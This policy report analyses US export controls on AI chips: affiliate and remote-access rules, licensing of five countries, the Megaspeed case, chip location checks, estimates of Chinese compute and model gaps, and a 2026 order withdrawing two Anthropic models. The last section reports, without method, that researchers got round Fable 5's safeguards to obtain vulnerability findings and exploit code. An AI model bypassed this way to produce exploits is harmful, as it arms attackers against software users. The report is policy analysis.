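When BIS puts a company on the Entity List, the restrictions do not automatically apply to its subsidiaries. BIS listed Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, in March 2023 but took another two years to list six of its subsidiaries. In September 2025 it adopted a rule under which any company owned 50% or more by listed companies would face the same licence requirements as its owners, without being listed itself. Shareholdings would be added together, so the rule would cover a company owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another.

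The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a trade truce. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027, two months beyond the original end date. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presented the extension as part of the truce. Exporters have reason to doubt that a rule against evasion will last if the government can trade it for concessions from Beijing.

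The suspension probably matters less than it seems for the most advanced chips, because sales to any Chinese-owned company already need a licence. It matters more for other goods, which an unlisted subsidiary can often buy without a licence. It could also affect H200 applications, because the January 2026 conditions exclude companies on the Entity List, but an unlisted subsidiary may still qualify.

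### Why renting escaped the rules

In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the export regulations, and it confirmed this in 2014 (Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). On this view, a cloud company that lets a customer in Shanghai use its computers in Malaysia exports nothing, because the customer receives neither the hardware nor controlled software. BIS gave this advice before the AI boom, when few people would have thought of rented computing power as a substitute for owning a restricted chip.

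BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, leaves most of that advice in place and regulates the chips instead. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that will provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The data centre can be anywhere abroad, and the rule also covers computing power for companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those countries.

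The rule also covers data centres that take on Chinese customers later. The export regulations treat a change in how someone uses a controlled item as a transfer, even if the item stays in the same building. A Malaysian operator that bought chips to serve local banks may therefore need a licence before renting them to Alibaba. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the requirement covers even an operator that had no part in the original export. It also applies when the chips are only a small part of a foreign-made system.

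The rule still appears to leave out Chinese companies that rent chips in American data centres, because it covers exports and transfers abroad. A group of senators had urged the Commerce Department on 12 November to deal with the American subsidiaries of Chinese companies, as well as with remote access and smuggling.

### What counts as significant

BIS sets the limit at 12 million "aggregate TPP", according to Morrison Foerster. If this is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved, the limit corresponds to the following numbers:

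| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,920 | 574 |
| B300 | 56,000 | 215 |

The limit would allow a Chinese company to run many ordinary applications, but not to train a leading model. DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s, which have the same TPP as the H100. Even 2,000 of them would total nearly 32 million TPP, more than two and a half times the limit.

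BIS counts linked data centres as one if they share resources and operate as a unified whole. This prevents an operator from staying below the limit by spreading a customer's work over several connected buildings. A company with sites in several countries therefore has to work out which of them count as linked. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to comment on the limit and the method of adding sites together.

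The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows each user. BIS argues that they do not pose the same security threat. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance, whose video apps depend on such systems, but it is hard to police because the same chips can train a language model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy from data such as power use and network traffic. But nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work, and an inspector would also need to distinguish recommender systems from other kinds of AI.

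The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications to serve Chinese customers remotely case by case. In January it kept a presumption of denial for Chinese companies that want to install chips in their own data centres outside China. Alibaba could therefore find it easier to rent H200s from a Malaysian company than to operate its own in Malaysia. This has some security logic because an independent operator can monitor its customer and cut off access, but it depends on the operator being willing to report a paying customer.

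### Five more countries

The November rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. BIS says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add others after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. The rule also restores the licence requirements for the countries covered in 2023, which had been in doubt since BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide framework.

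Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter files reports. These are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia without waiting for a licence, while a Malaysian or Japanese competitor there has to apply for one. The exemption does not cover the rule on Chinese customers, so the American company would still need a licence to provide them with significant computing power.

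BIS can defend the exemption by arguing that American companies are easier to investigate and punish. But the exemption also means that a rule against diversion to China gives those companies a commercial advantage over every local rival in five other markets.

The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in countries subject to a licence requirement to show that a processor made for them falls below the thresholds. BIS wants to stop companies from using foreign factories to obtain advanced chips of their own.

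### When the new requirements start

| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| Licences for new shipments to covered data centres | 19 November 2026 |
| Licences for the five countries | 19 November 2026 |
| End of the conditional exemption for shipments already on their way | 30 days after publication |
| Deadline for public comments | 19 January 2027 |
| Deadline for data centres already serving Chinese customers to obtain a licence | 17 February 2027 |

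The 90-day period applies only to existing services, although some early reports said that the whole rule would start after 90 days. An operator that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions".

This deadline may be very hard to meet, because operators have to obtain a licence within 90 days, not just apply for one. An ordinary application can take that long even under the official timetable, and exporters in the CSIS survey typically reported much longer waits. A data centre that applied on the first day could still have to choose between disconnecting its customers and risking its future supply of chips.

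BIS issued the rule as an "interim final" rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. This gave Chinese customers less time to reserve computing power before the rule applied, but the industry had criticised the same lack of consultation in the 2025 framework. Morrison Foerster says BIS makes "contestable" claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier data-centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. If BIS acted on those claims, companies could face penalties for business that its own published advice seemed to allow.

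### Megaspeed and the limits of enforcement

The rule came out during a dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that US officials suspect the company of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, who used to run Megaspeed.

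The suspicion concerns the physical movement of chips, which would have been illegal without a licence. Renting out chips that stayed in Malaysia was different because BIS had advised that remote computing was not an export. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), the Justice and Commerce departments said only that criminal conduct "may have occurred" and did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials in their statement. Singapore has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers sent through its territory to Malaysia.

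According to the departments, Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for records until May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, American agents carried out checks in Singapore with local police, and the Justice Department took over the criminal case. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed.

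Officials can have good reasons for such a delay, since an early restriction might warn a suspect that it is under investigation. But Trump said that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid damaging relations with China. If that is right, more inspectors would not have led to earlier restrictions. Democrats on two House committees have asked Lutnick whether officials halted the inquiry and whether Nvidia contacted investigators, but their questions are not evidence that either happened.

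The case also shows how uncertain estimates of smuggling are. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Alice Huang helped arrange $12 billion of deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and that some of the chips may have gone to China. If the reports are accurate, diverting 2% of those purchases would have involved more money than the entire Texas case.

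The dispute between the departments may explain the unusual authorship of the November rule, which BIS (2026) said was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. BIS still has to process the applications and investigate violations.

Avellar and Grunewald describe the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, as having a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the bureau for the 2027 fiscal year, up from $191 million in 2025, but they expect that it would still be short of resources. Each extension of the licence requirement also adds applications to a system that already had a backlog. Officials then have less time to examine suspicious sales because they must also approve harmless ones to countries such as Brazil.

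### Checking where chips are

Ansari argues that the export controls take for granted several things that they cannot themselves provide, including the ability to detect diversion and to check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale. Avellar and Grunewald examine ways to fill this gap within about a year:

| Method | Effectiveness, as rated by Avellar and Grunewald | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
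| Tracing export documents | Low | Documents can be false |
| Visiting the data centre | High | Expensive and intrusive |
| Inspecting by video | Medium | Easier to stage than a visit |
| Asking buyers to return randomly chosen chips | High | Disrupts the buyer's work |
| Measuring the chip's response time | High | Little information before installation |
| Checking the customer's identity and ownership | Medium | No monitoring after the sale |

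The response-time method relies on a physical limit. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which returns a reply that only that chip could have produced. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so

maximum distance by fibre = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most about 1,000 kilometres away and therefore cannot be in mainland China. A slow response is harder to interpret because the network may be congested. The method is therefore better at confirming that a chip is where it should be than at proving that someone has moved it, and someone still has to investigate when a chip stops responding.

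Checking a chip's location would help against smuggling but not against unlicensed remote access, since a rented chip stays where the operator said it would be. To control remote access, officials need to know who the customers are and how much computing power each one uses. Cloud companies already collect much of this information for billing. Meters built into the chip could provide stronger evidence, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

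The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced on 26 March 2026, would make some form of verification compulsory. It would require the Commerce Department to establish security mechanisms for exported chips, and its supporters expect these to include location checks. The text of the annual defence bill released in December included the act, but it was not yet law. Beijing had already cited the original proposal when it questioned the security of the H20, so mandatory tracking could make some foreign buyers more suspicious of American chips, even if the mechanism only reports a chip's location and cannot shut it down.

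The Remote Access Security Act, introduced by the New York Republican Michael Lawler, would extend the export control statute to remote access. ABC News reported in November that it had passed the House, but it was not among the three export-control acts reported to be in the defence bill. The November rule makes the act less urgent but not redundant, because BIS can withdraw the rule at any time, as it did with the worldwide framework. A statute could also give BIS clearer authority over the service itself, perhaps including services from American data centres.

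### The cost to third countries

The November rule may harm data-centre companies in countries such as Malaysia or Brazil mainly through delay. A company that needs a licence cannot promise its customers a start date as confidently as an American rival that does not need one. It may also have to investigate who owns its customers and turn away Chinese customers.

BIS says it will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that possible consequences include import restrictions and tighter licence requirements. Singapore responded by reviewing the rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). American policy remained uncertain after the rule's publication on 19 November. On 20 November Trump told reporters that the United States was "not allowing data centers to go into other countries" because China would take them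 all. The rule contains no such general prohibition. Trump also promised "tremendous penalties" for companies, but gave no details and said he had not briefed his officials.

Critics of wide licensing argue that this treatment will drive countries to other suppliers. This is plausible over several years, because a government planning a national computing project will be wary of depending on permission that Washington can withdraw. In the short term, however, buyers have few other options. AMD's chips are subject to the same rules as Nvidia's, so the main alternative is Chinese chips, whose makers have to supply a large home market first. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced plans to install 3,000 of Huawei's AI chips, then withdrew the statement within days.

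Washington has also tried to make Chinese chips riskier to use. On the day BIS abandoned the worldwide framework, it warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere could violate American export rules. The warning may keep some buyers with American suppliers for now, but it also gives them another reason to want chips that are not subject to American law.

The exemption for American companies makes a mass departure less likely, because customers in the five countries can still rent computing power from American cloud providers. Nvidia may therefore lose few sales, since those providers would buy many of the chips that local companies could not. Local companies would be hurt more than Nvidia, and their governments would have less control over the computing power on their own territory.

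## What the controls did to chip sales and to Chinese AI

The effects of a licence requirement on American chip sales, on Chinese computing power and on the quality of Chinese AI models need separate evidence. American companies can lose sales without China running short of computing power, because buyers may switch to Chinese chips or rent American ones abroad. A shortage may also do little harm to Chinese models if developers learn to manage with fewer chips.

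### Nvidia's sales to China

Nvidia's revenue from China grew after the controls began, but much more slowly than its revenue elsewhere. In its annual reports, Nvidia counted Chinese sales by the customer's billing address until 2025 and now counts them by the location of the customer's headquarters. Bullfincher's *NVIDIA Corporation's Revenue by Region* reproduces part of the billing-address series.

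| Period ending | China, by billing address | Share of total | China, by headquarters | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2022 | $7.1 billion | 26% | – | – |
| Year to January 2023 | $5.8 billion | 21% | – | – |
| Year to January 2024 | $10.3 billion | 17% | $12.3 billion | 20% |
| Year to January 2025 | $17.1 billion | 13% | $25.0 billion | 19% |
| Year to January 2026 | – | – | $19.7 billion | 9% |
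| Six months to July 2026 | – | – | $12.4 billion | 7% |

The year to January 2022 was the last full year before the controls. Over the next three years, Nvidia's revenue from China, measured by the older method, more than doubled, while China's share of the company's total revenue halved.

The fall in China's share of Nvidia's revenue is weak evidence of lost sales, because the company's American revenue was growing so fast. In the year to January 2026, Nvidia's Chinese revenue fell by $5.4 billion, largely because of the H20 halt. If Chinese revenue had stayed level, China's share would still have dropped from 19% to about 11%. Growth elsewhere therefore explains nearly four-fifths of that year's fall in share.

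If China had kept its 26% share, Nvidia would have sold about $57 billion there in the year to January 2026, almost three times what it did. This is close to Jensen Huang's estimate that the market could be worth about $50 billion to Nvidia in 2025. But both figures probably overstate what the controls cost the company. American cloud companies increased their spending enormously after 2022, so China's share would probably have fallen anyway. Nvidia has also had trouble making enough chips (it reported supply constraints in its report for the quarter to July 2026), and a company in that position can often sell a chip intended for China to someone else. The H20 was an exception because it had almost no market outside China.

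The Chinese total in the same report is a poor guide to sales of licensed chips. Revenue from customers with headquarters in China reached $7.9 billion that quarter, twice the figure a year earlier. Hopper data-centre chips shipped to China made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue, or under $0.9 billion. At least $7 billion must have come from other products, or from goods delivered outside China. For example, a Chinese computer maker that sells laptops with Nvidia graphics around the world counts as a Chinese customer.

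The total may leave out some sales to China, because chips sold to a Taiwanese company that builds servers for a Chinese buyer count as sales to Taiwan. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in the year to January 2026 was for users in the United States and Europe, but it does not say which countries the rest was for.

The licensed sales were also less profitable than they look. Nvidia reported that it could not pass any of the 25% import tariff on to its Chinese customers. It also took a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of the year for H200 stock and purchase commitments it no longer expected to need.

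### Other American suppliers

Nvidia is a poor guide to how export controls affect a typical supplier, because demand for its products surged soon after the controls began. Economists can avoid this problem by comparing many suppliers, some affected by controls and others not.

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, used supply-chain records to identify American companies whose Chinese customers had become subject to export controls. These suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including those the controls did not cover. The study found no evidence that the suppliers moved their supply chains back to the United States or to friendly countries. Their shares underperformed, erasing $130 billion in market value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell.

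The $130 billion is what investors expected the suppliers to lose, which may differ from what they actually lost. The study also concerns controls on particular Chinese companies in many industries, so its estimate cannot be applied directly to a rule based on chip performance. But it suggests that controls can stop trade they were never meant to cover, which fits the complaints about uncertainty that exporters made in the CSIS and US-China Business Council surveys.

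### How many chips China makes

Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, could have $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, at least 60% more than in 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited in Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*. The estimate is based on orders, most of them for the Ascend 950PR, which went into mass production in March. In the autumn of 2026, Nvidia's data-centre business took about ten days to bring in $12 billion in revenue.

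Revenue is a rough measure of output because Huawei and Nvidia charge different prices. Researchers therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses this formula:

H100-equivalents per chip = the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's

Measured in H100-equivalents, an H200 counts as 1 and an H20 as 0.15. Huawei rates the 950PR at 1,000 trillion operations per second, about half the H100's 1,979 trillion, so it counts as 0.5. Assuming Huawei earns $10,000 to $20,000 per chip, though contract prices vary, $12 billion would buy 600,000 to 1.2 million chips, or roughly 300,000 to 600,000 H100-equivalents. If the 579,868 chips that American officials had allowed Nvidia to sell to China by May 2026 were all H200s, they would provide about as much computing power as the top of that range.

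Huawei could apparently sell more chips if it could make them. At its annual conference in September 2026, it brought forward the release of the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company also admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. While Huawei's supply is short, H200s sold to Chinese companies mostly add to China's computing power instead of replacing Huawei's chips.

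Two shortages limit Chinese chip production. One is in manufacturing, because China's leading foundry, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits. It can make fairly advanced processors with older machines, but this takes more steps and usually leaves more of the chips defective.

The other shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, and it is probably the tighter one in 2026. According to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026), the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC had a record year, but by late November no Chinese company was producing this type of memory in volume. Huawei sells chips with its own brand of the memory but has not named the manufacturer. If the memory comes from stocks bought before the United States restricted it in 2024, Huawei's output could fall when they run out, but if a Chinese factory is making it, output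 can keep growing.

Huawei's sales may overstate what China can make for itself. In 2025 TechInsights, which takes chips apart to study them, found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in Huawei's Ascend 910C.

Market-share forecasts are even less informative about China's capacity to make chips. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese chips to take nearly the whole market. Foreign sales fall when Washington restricts exports and Beijing restricts imports, so domestic makers can reach 90% of the market without increasing production.

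### How much computing power China has

*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025. That was less than any one of the largest American cloud companies owned, and China's share had fallen over time. The estimate is based on company accounts and analysts' sales estimates. It covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by customers in mainland China but leaves out some others.

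Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, tried to total the computing power available to Chinese companies by adding up chip shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and an estimate of what they rent from Western cloud providers. A colleague checked the total in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* by estimating how much computing power China's AI work requires.

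*How Much US Compute Is China Renting from the Cloud?* estimates the most uncertain part of such a total. It takes the capacity of American cloud providers, subtracts what American AI labs rent, and sets upper and lower limits on what Chinese companies could be using.

| What the estimate covers | H100-equivalents | Source |
|---|---|---|
| World total, January 2026 | More than 15 million | The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) |
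| Chips owned by Chinese companies, end of 2025 | About 800,000 (5% of that total) | Calculated from Epoch AI |
| Computing power available to China, counted by supply | 2.7 million | ChinaTalk |
| Computing power China needs, counted by use | 2.8 million | ChinaTalk |
| American cloud capacity rented by Chinese companies | 670,000 to 9 million | *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* |
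| OpenAI alone | 1.7 million | Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* |

ChinaTalk's supply estimate is more than three times Epoch AI's, mainly, it seems, because it counts rented and smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's two estimates agree, but that only modestly supports either one. The authors did not share their numbers until they had finished, but the second estimate relied on a good deal of guesswork, and its author acknowledged that both could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out.

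The upper limit for rented capacity, 9 million H100-equivalents, is a theoretical maximum. It would mean that Chinese companies were renting more than half of the about 16 million that American cloud providers own. But even the lower limit of 670,000 is close to Epoch AI's figure for all the chips that Chinese companies own.

The United States is far ahead on all of these estimates except the theoretical maximum. American cloud providers alone have about six times the computing power that ChinaTalk attributes to China, and part of China's total is rented from them. The gap is also wide for individual sites. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

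Licensing decisions could narrow this gap considerably. If Nvidia and AMD had delivered every chip approved by May 2026, and all were H200s and MI325Xs, Chinese companies would have gained nearly a million H100-equivalents, more than Epoch AI estimates they owned at the end of 2025. Beijing's import restrictions therefore did as much as any American rule that year to limit China's computing power.

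Like the American thresholds, H100-equivalents don't account for memory, so all these figures undervalue the H20, which China bought in large numbers. They also don't measure how well chips work together or how much effort it takes to move software to Huawei's chips.

### How far behind Chinese models are

Researchers often measure the gap between AI models in months. They take a model's score on a set of tests, find the first rival that scored as well, and count the time between the two releases. Most of these studies compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which are available only through the developer's service. Since the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, the gap roughly measures the distance between the two countries.

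*How far behind is open-source AI?* applies this method to an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It puts GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in its data, 3.4 months behind the first closed model that scored as well, and DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months since January 2026. It compares the difference in ability to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

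The gap seems to be somewhat wider in cybersecurity, which matters more to the national-security case. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested the same two Chinese models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that they performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so Chinese models seem to have been catching up.

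The estimated gap between Chinese and American models can change by several months depending on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train a model on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably more reliable. The estimates of two to four months may therefore understate how far Chinese models trail. They also leave out the stronger models that American labs have in-house but haven't released.

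The gap can also change suddenly. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, matched a level that closed models had reached almost ten months earlier. A month later, DeepSeek released R1, which reasons through a problem before answering, and came much closer to the best American model of that kind.

Together, these measurements suggest that China's best models in 2026 were between two and ten months behind, depending on the task, and that the gap had narrowed since 2025. China's share of the world's computing power was falling over much of the same period. The controls may have helped to keep China short of chips, but this has not so far left it similarly short of good models.

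### What Chinese developers say about chips

Several leading Chinese developers have said that a shortage of chips holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese publication 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model had narrower knowledge of the world than leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power.

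In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years. He said OpenAI could devote enormous computing power to research on its next generation of models, while his own team used most of its computing power to serve customers.

Developers may have reasons to exaggerate. A company that trails its rivals may prefer to blame a foreign government, and one that wants permission to import H200s has to persuade Beijing that Chinese chips are not good enough. But DeepSeek's statement is specific, appeared in a technical document, and drew attention to a weakness in the company's own product. Lin's comment is also useful because it describes an effect that test scores don't measure. A developer with few chips may still train one excellent model, but it can run fewer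 experiments and serve fewer users.

### Why cause is hard to establish

Measuring the effect of the controls requires comparing Chinese AI with what it would be like without them. Comparing it with American AI is a poor substitute.

The controls were loose for much of the period. Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 until late 2023 and the H20 until April 2025. They also had time to stockpile, since each new rule followed months of speculation and left some products on sale. Data centres use chips for years, so a model released in 2025 may have been trained largely on chips bought legally in 2023. Its quality is therefore weak evidence of the effect of a strict control lasting a decade.

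Rented and smuggled chips have a similar effect. If Chinese developers did much of their work on American chips in Malaysia, a small gap between Chinese and American models shows that the controls were incomplete, not that computing power is unimportant.

Greater efficiency can also make up for missing chips. Suppose better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, and a Chinese developer has a quarter of the computing power of its American rival. The Chinese developer would then need two halvings, or 16 months, to match the rival's result. These numbers are invented but not extreme, and the gaps researchers measure are much shorter than 16 months.

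One explanation is that Chinese developers can learn from others' work. They read published research, and American companies have accused some of them of training on the answers of American models. Another is that national totals do not show how much computing power any one developer has. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to the leading developers, so a Chinese company that concentrates its chips on one model can compete with far richer rivals.

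The controls may also have caused some of the efficiency. For example, DeepSeek developed methods to cope with the H800's slow connections. But every AI company wants to cut its costs, and American developers could adopt the techniques DeepSeek published.

China also lacks computing power because its technology companies have spent much less than American ones. In February 2025, Alibaba planned to invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud and AI equipment over three years, which was a large sum by Chinese standards. Epoch AI puts worldwide investment of this kind at nearly $1 trillion a year. Alibaba might have spent more if it could have bought better chips, so the controls may explain some, but probably not all, of the difference in spending.

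The growth of Huawei's chip business is equally hard to attribute to the controls. China set up a national fund for its semiconductor industry in 2014 and made self-sufficiency in chips a goal of its *Made in China 2025* plan the following year. Huawei released its first Ascend chips in 2018 and 2019. In 2019, three years before the AI chip controls, the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, which gave the company a reason to replace American technology. Beijing would have supported Huawei without the 2022 rules, although perhaps with less money, and Huawei might have had fewer willing customers.

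The US halt on H20 sales in April 2025 comes closest to a natural experiment, because it was sudden and the chip had been selling well. If orders for Chinese chips jumped in the following weeks, the halt would be the obvious cause. But this test works only until the end of July, when Beijing began to discourage H20 purchases. Huawei's sales growth in 2026 therefore reflects both governments' restrictions.

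### A preserved lead or a new competitor?

Supporters say the controls preserved an American lead. China has a small fraction of the world's computing power, its largest chipmaker cannot meet demand, and its developers complain of shortages. In their view, the small gap in quality between American and Chinese models will widen, because the Chinese models depend on older American chips that will become less competitive every year.

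Critics say the controls created a competitor by giving Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. In their view, the gap in computing power is temporary.

Both views could be right about different periods. A control might slow Chinese AI for five years and then leave Nvidia facing a stronger rival for the next twenty. Whether that is a good bargain depends on how valuable the five years are, which is partly a question about how quickly AI will become decisive for security. But several observations would help to show which effect is larger:

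| What to observe | If the controls preserved a lead | If they built a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between Chinese and American models as the H800s and H20s age | Widens | Stays small or closes |
| Huawei's output after stocks of foreign memory run out | Stalls | Keeps growing |
| Purchases when both governments allow a free choice | Mostly Nvidia | Mostly Chinese chips |
| Huawei's AI chip sales outside China | Few | Many, without heavy subsidies |
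| Chinese progress in AI chips compared with chips that American companies can still sell freely | Similar | Faster |

The evidence available in December 2026 is mixed. The narrowing gap between models favours the critics, though smuggling and renting could also explain it. The reported orders from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent for Nvidia's graphics cards favour the supporters, because they suggest that Huawei had not yet won over China's largest buyers. Huawei's supply problems have left it few chips to sell abroad, so its low foreign sales do not yet show whether customers there would want its chips.

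The last comparison in the table would be the most informative, because it separates the effect of the controls from China's general support for its chip industry. If Chinese companies improved just as quickly in products that American rivals could still sell in China, critics would struggle to blame export licensing for Huawei's progress. The test would be imperfect because Beijing gives more help to the industries it considers most vulnerable, and American controls affect which ones those are.

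The Chinese memory maker CXMT is trying to produce high-bandwidth memory in volume. If it succeeds in 2027 or 2028, Huawei could turn many more of its processors into finished chips, and the United States would have to decide whether to keep refusing sales to customers who had a domestic alternative. If CXMT fails, China's computing power will continue to depend heavily on the chips that Washington licenses and Beijing lets in.

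## The same instrument applied to AI models, rare earths and chipmaking tools

The US chip controls are one recent case of a government closing a market by requiring licences. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied the same power to two American AI models, which went offline around the world. China has required licences for several rare earths since April 2025, and delays in granting them stopped car production in North America, Europe and Japan. Before the chip controls began, the Netherlands had blocked sales of the most advanced chipmaking machine to China, and Japan had slowed shipments of chip materials to South Korea.

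### Two AI models withdrawn worldwide

Anthropic, an American AI developer, released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and the company gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

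Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter, like the one Nvidia had received in 2022. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it. Anthropic needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement covered foreign nationals in the United States and the company's own foreign employees, because American law treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

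Anthropic could not reliably tell in real time which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not restrict. The chip controls never had this effect, because Nvidia can refuse orders from China and still sell to American customers.

Applying for licences would not have solved the problem quickly. If a million foreign users had each needed a licence, BIS would have taken more than 30 years to process the applications at its 2025 pace. Officials could have issued one licence for many users, but Anthropic would still have had to find out who those users were.

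#### The reasons for the order

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

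Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that evening, objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. One was the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, so blocking Fable 5 would not have kept this particular ability from China. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

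The government's best argument is that someone who defeated all of Fable 5's safeguards could have given the public the abilities of Mythos 5, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials who had just learned of a partial bypass might reasonably have wanted to stop access while they checked how far it went. That would justify a short pause, but it does not explain why they acted before giving the company written evidence.

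Some observers suspected a political motive, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in February the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk. No other developer is known to have received such a letter. But on 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to partners whose names it had shared with the government. Officials were therefore concerned about powerful models from other developers too, even if they treated Anthropic more harshly.

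#### Was the order legal?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Lutnick relied on two provisions. Section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second provision, in the Export Administration Regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

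Neither provision fits the order well. Section 4817 is meant for technologies the government has identified through a process involving several departments and public comment. The military intelligence provision names specific countries, whereas the letter covered every foreign person, including those in allied countries. Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises exporters, accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for seeing a risk, but it knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds.

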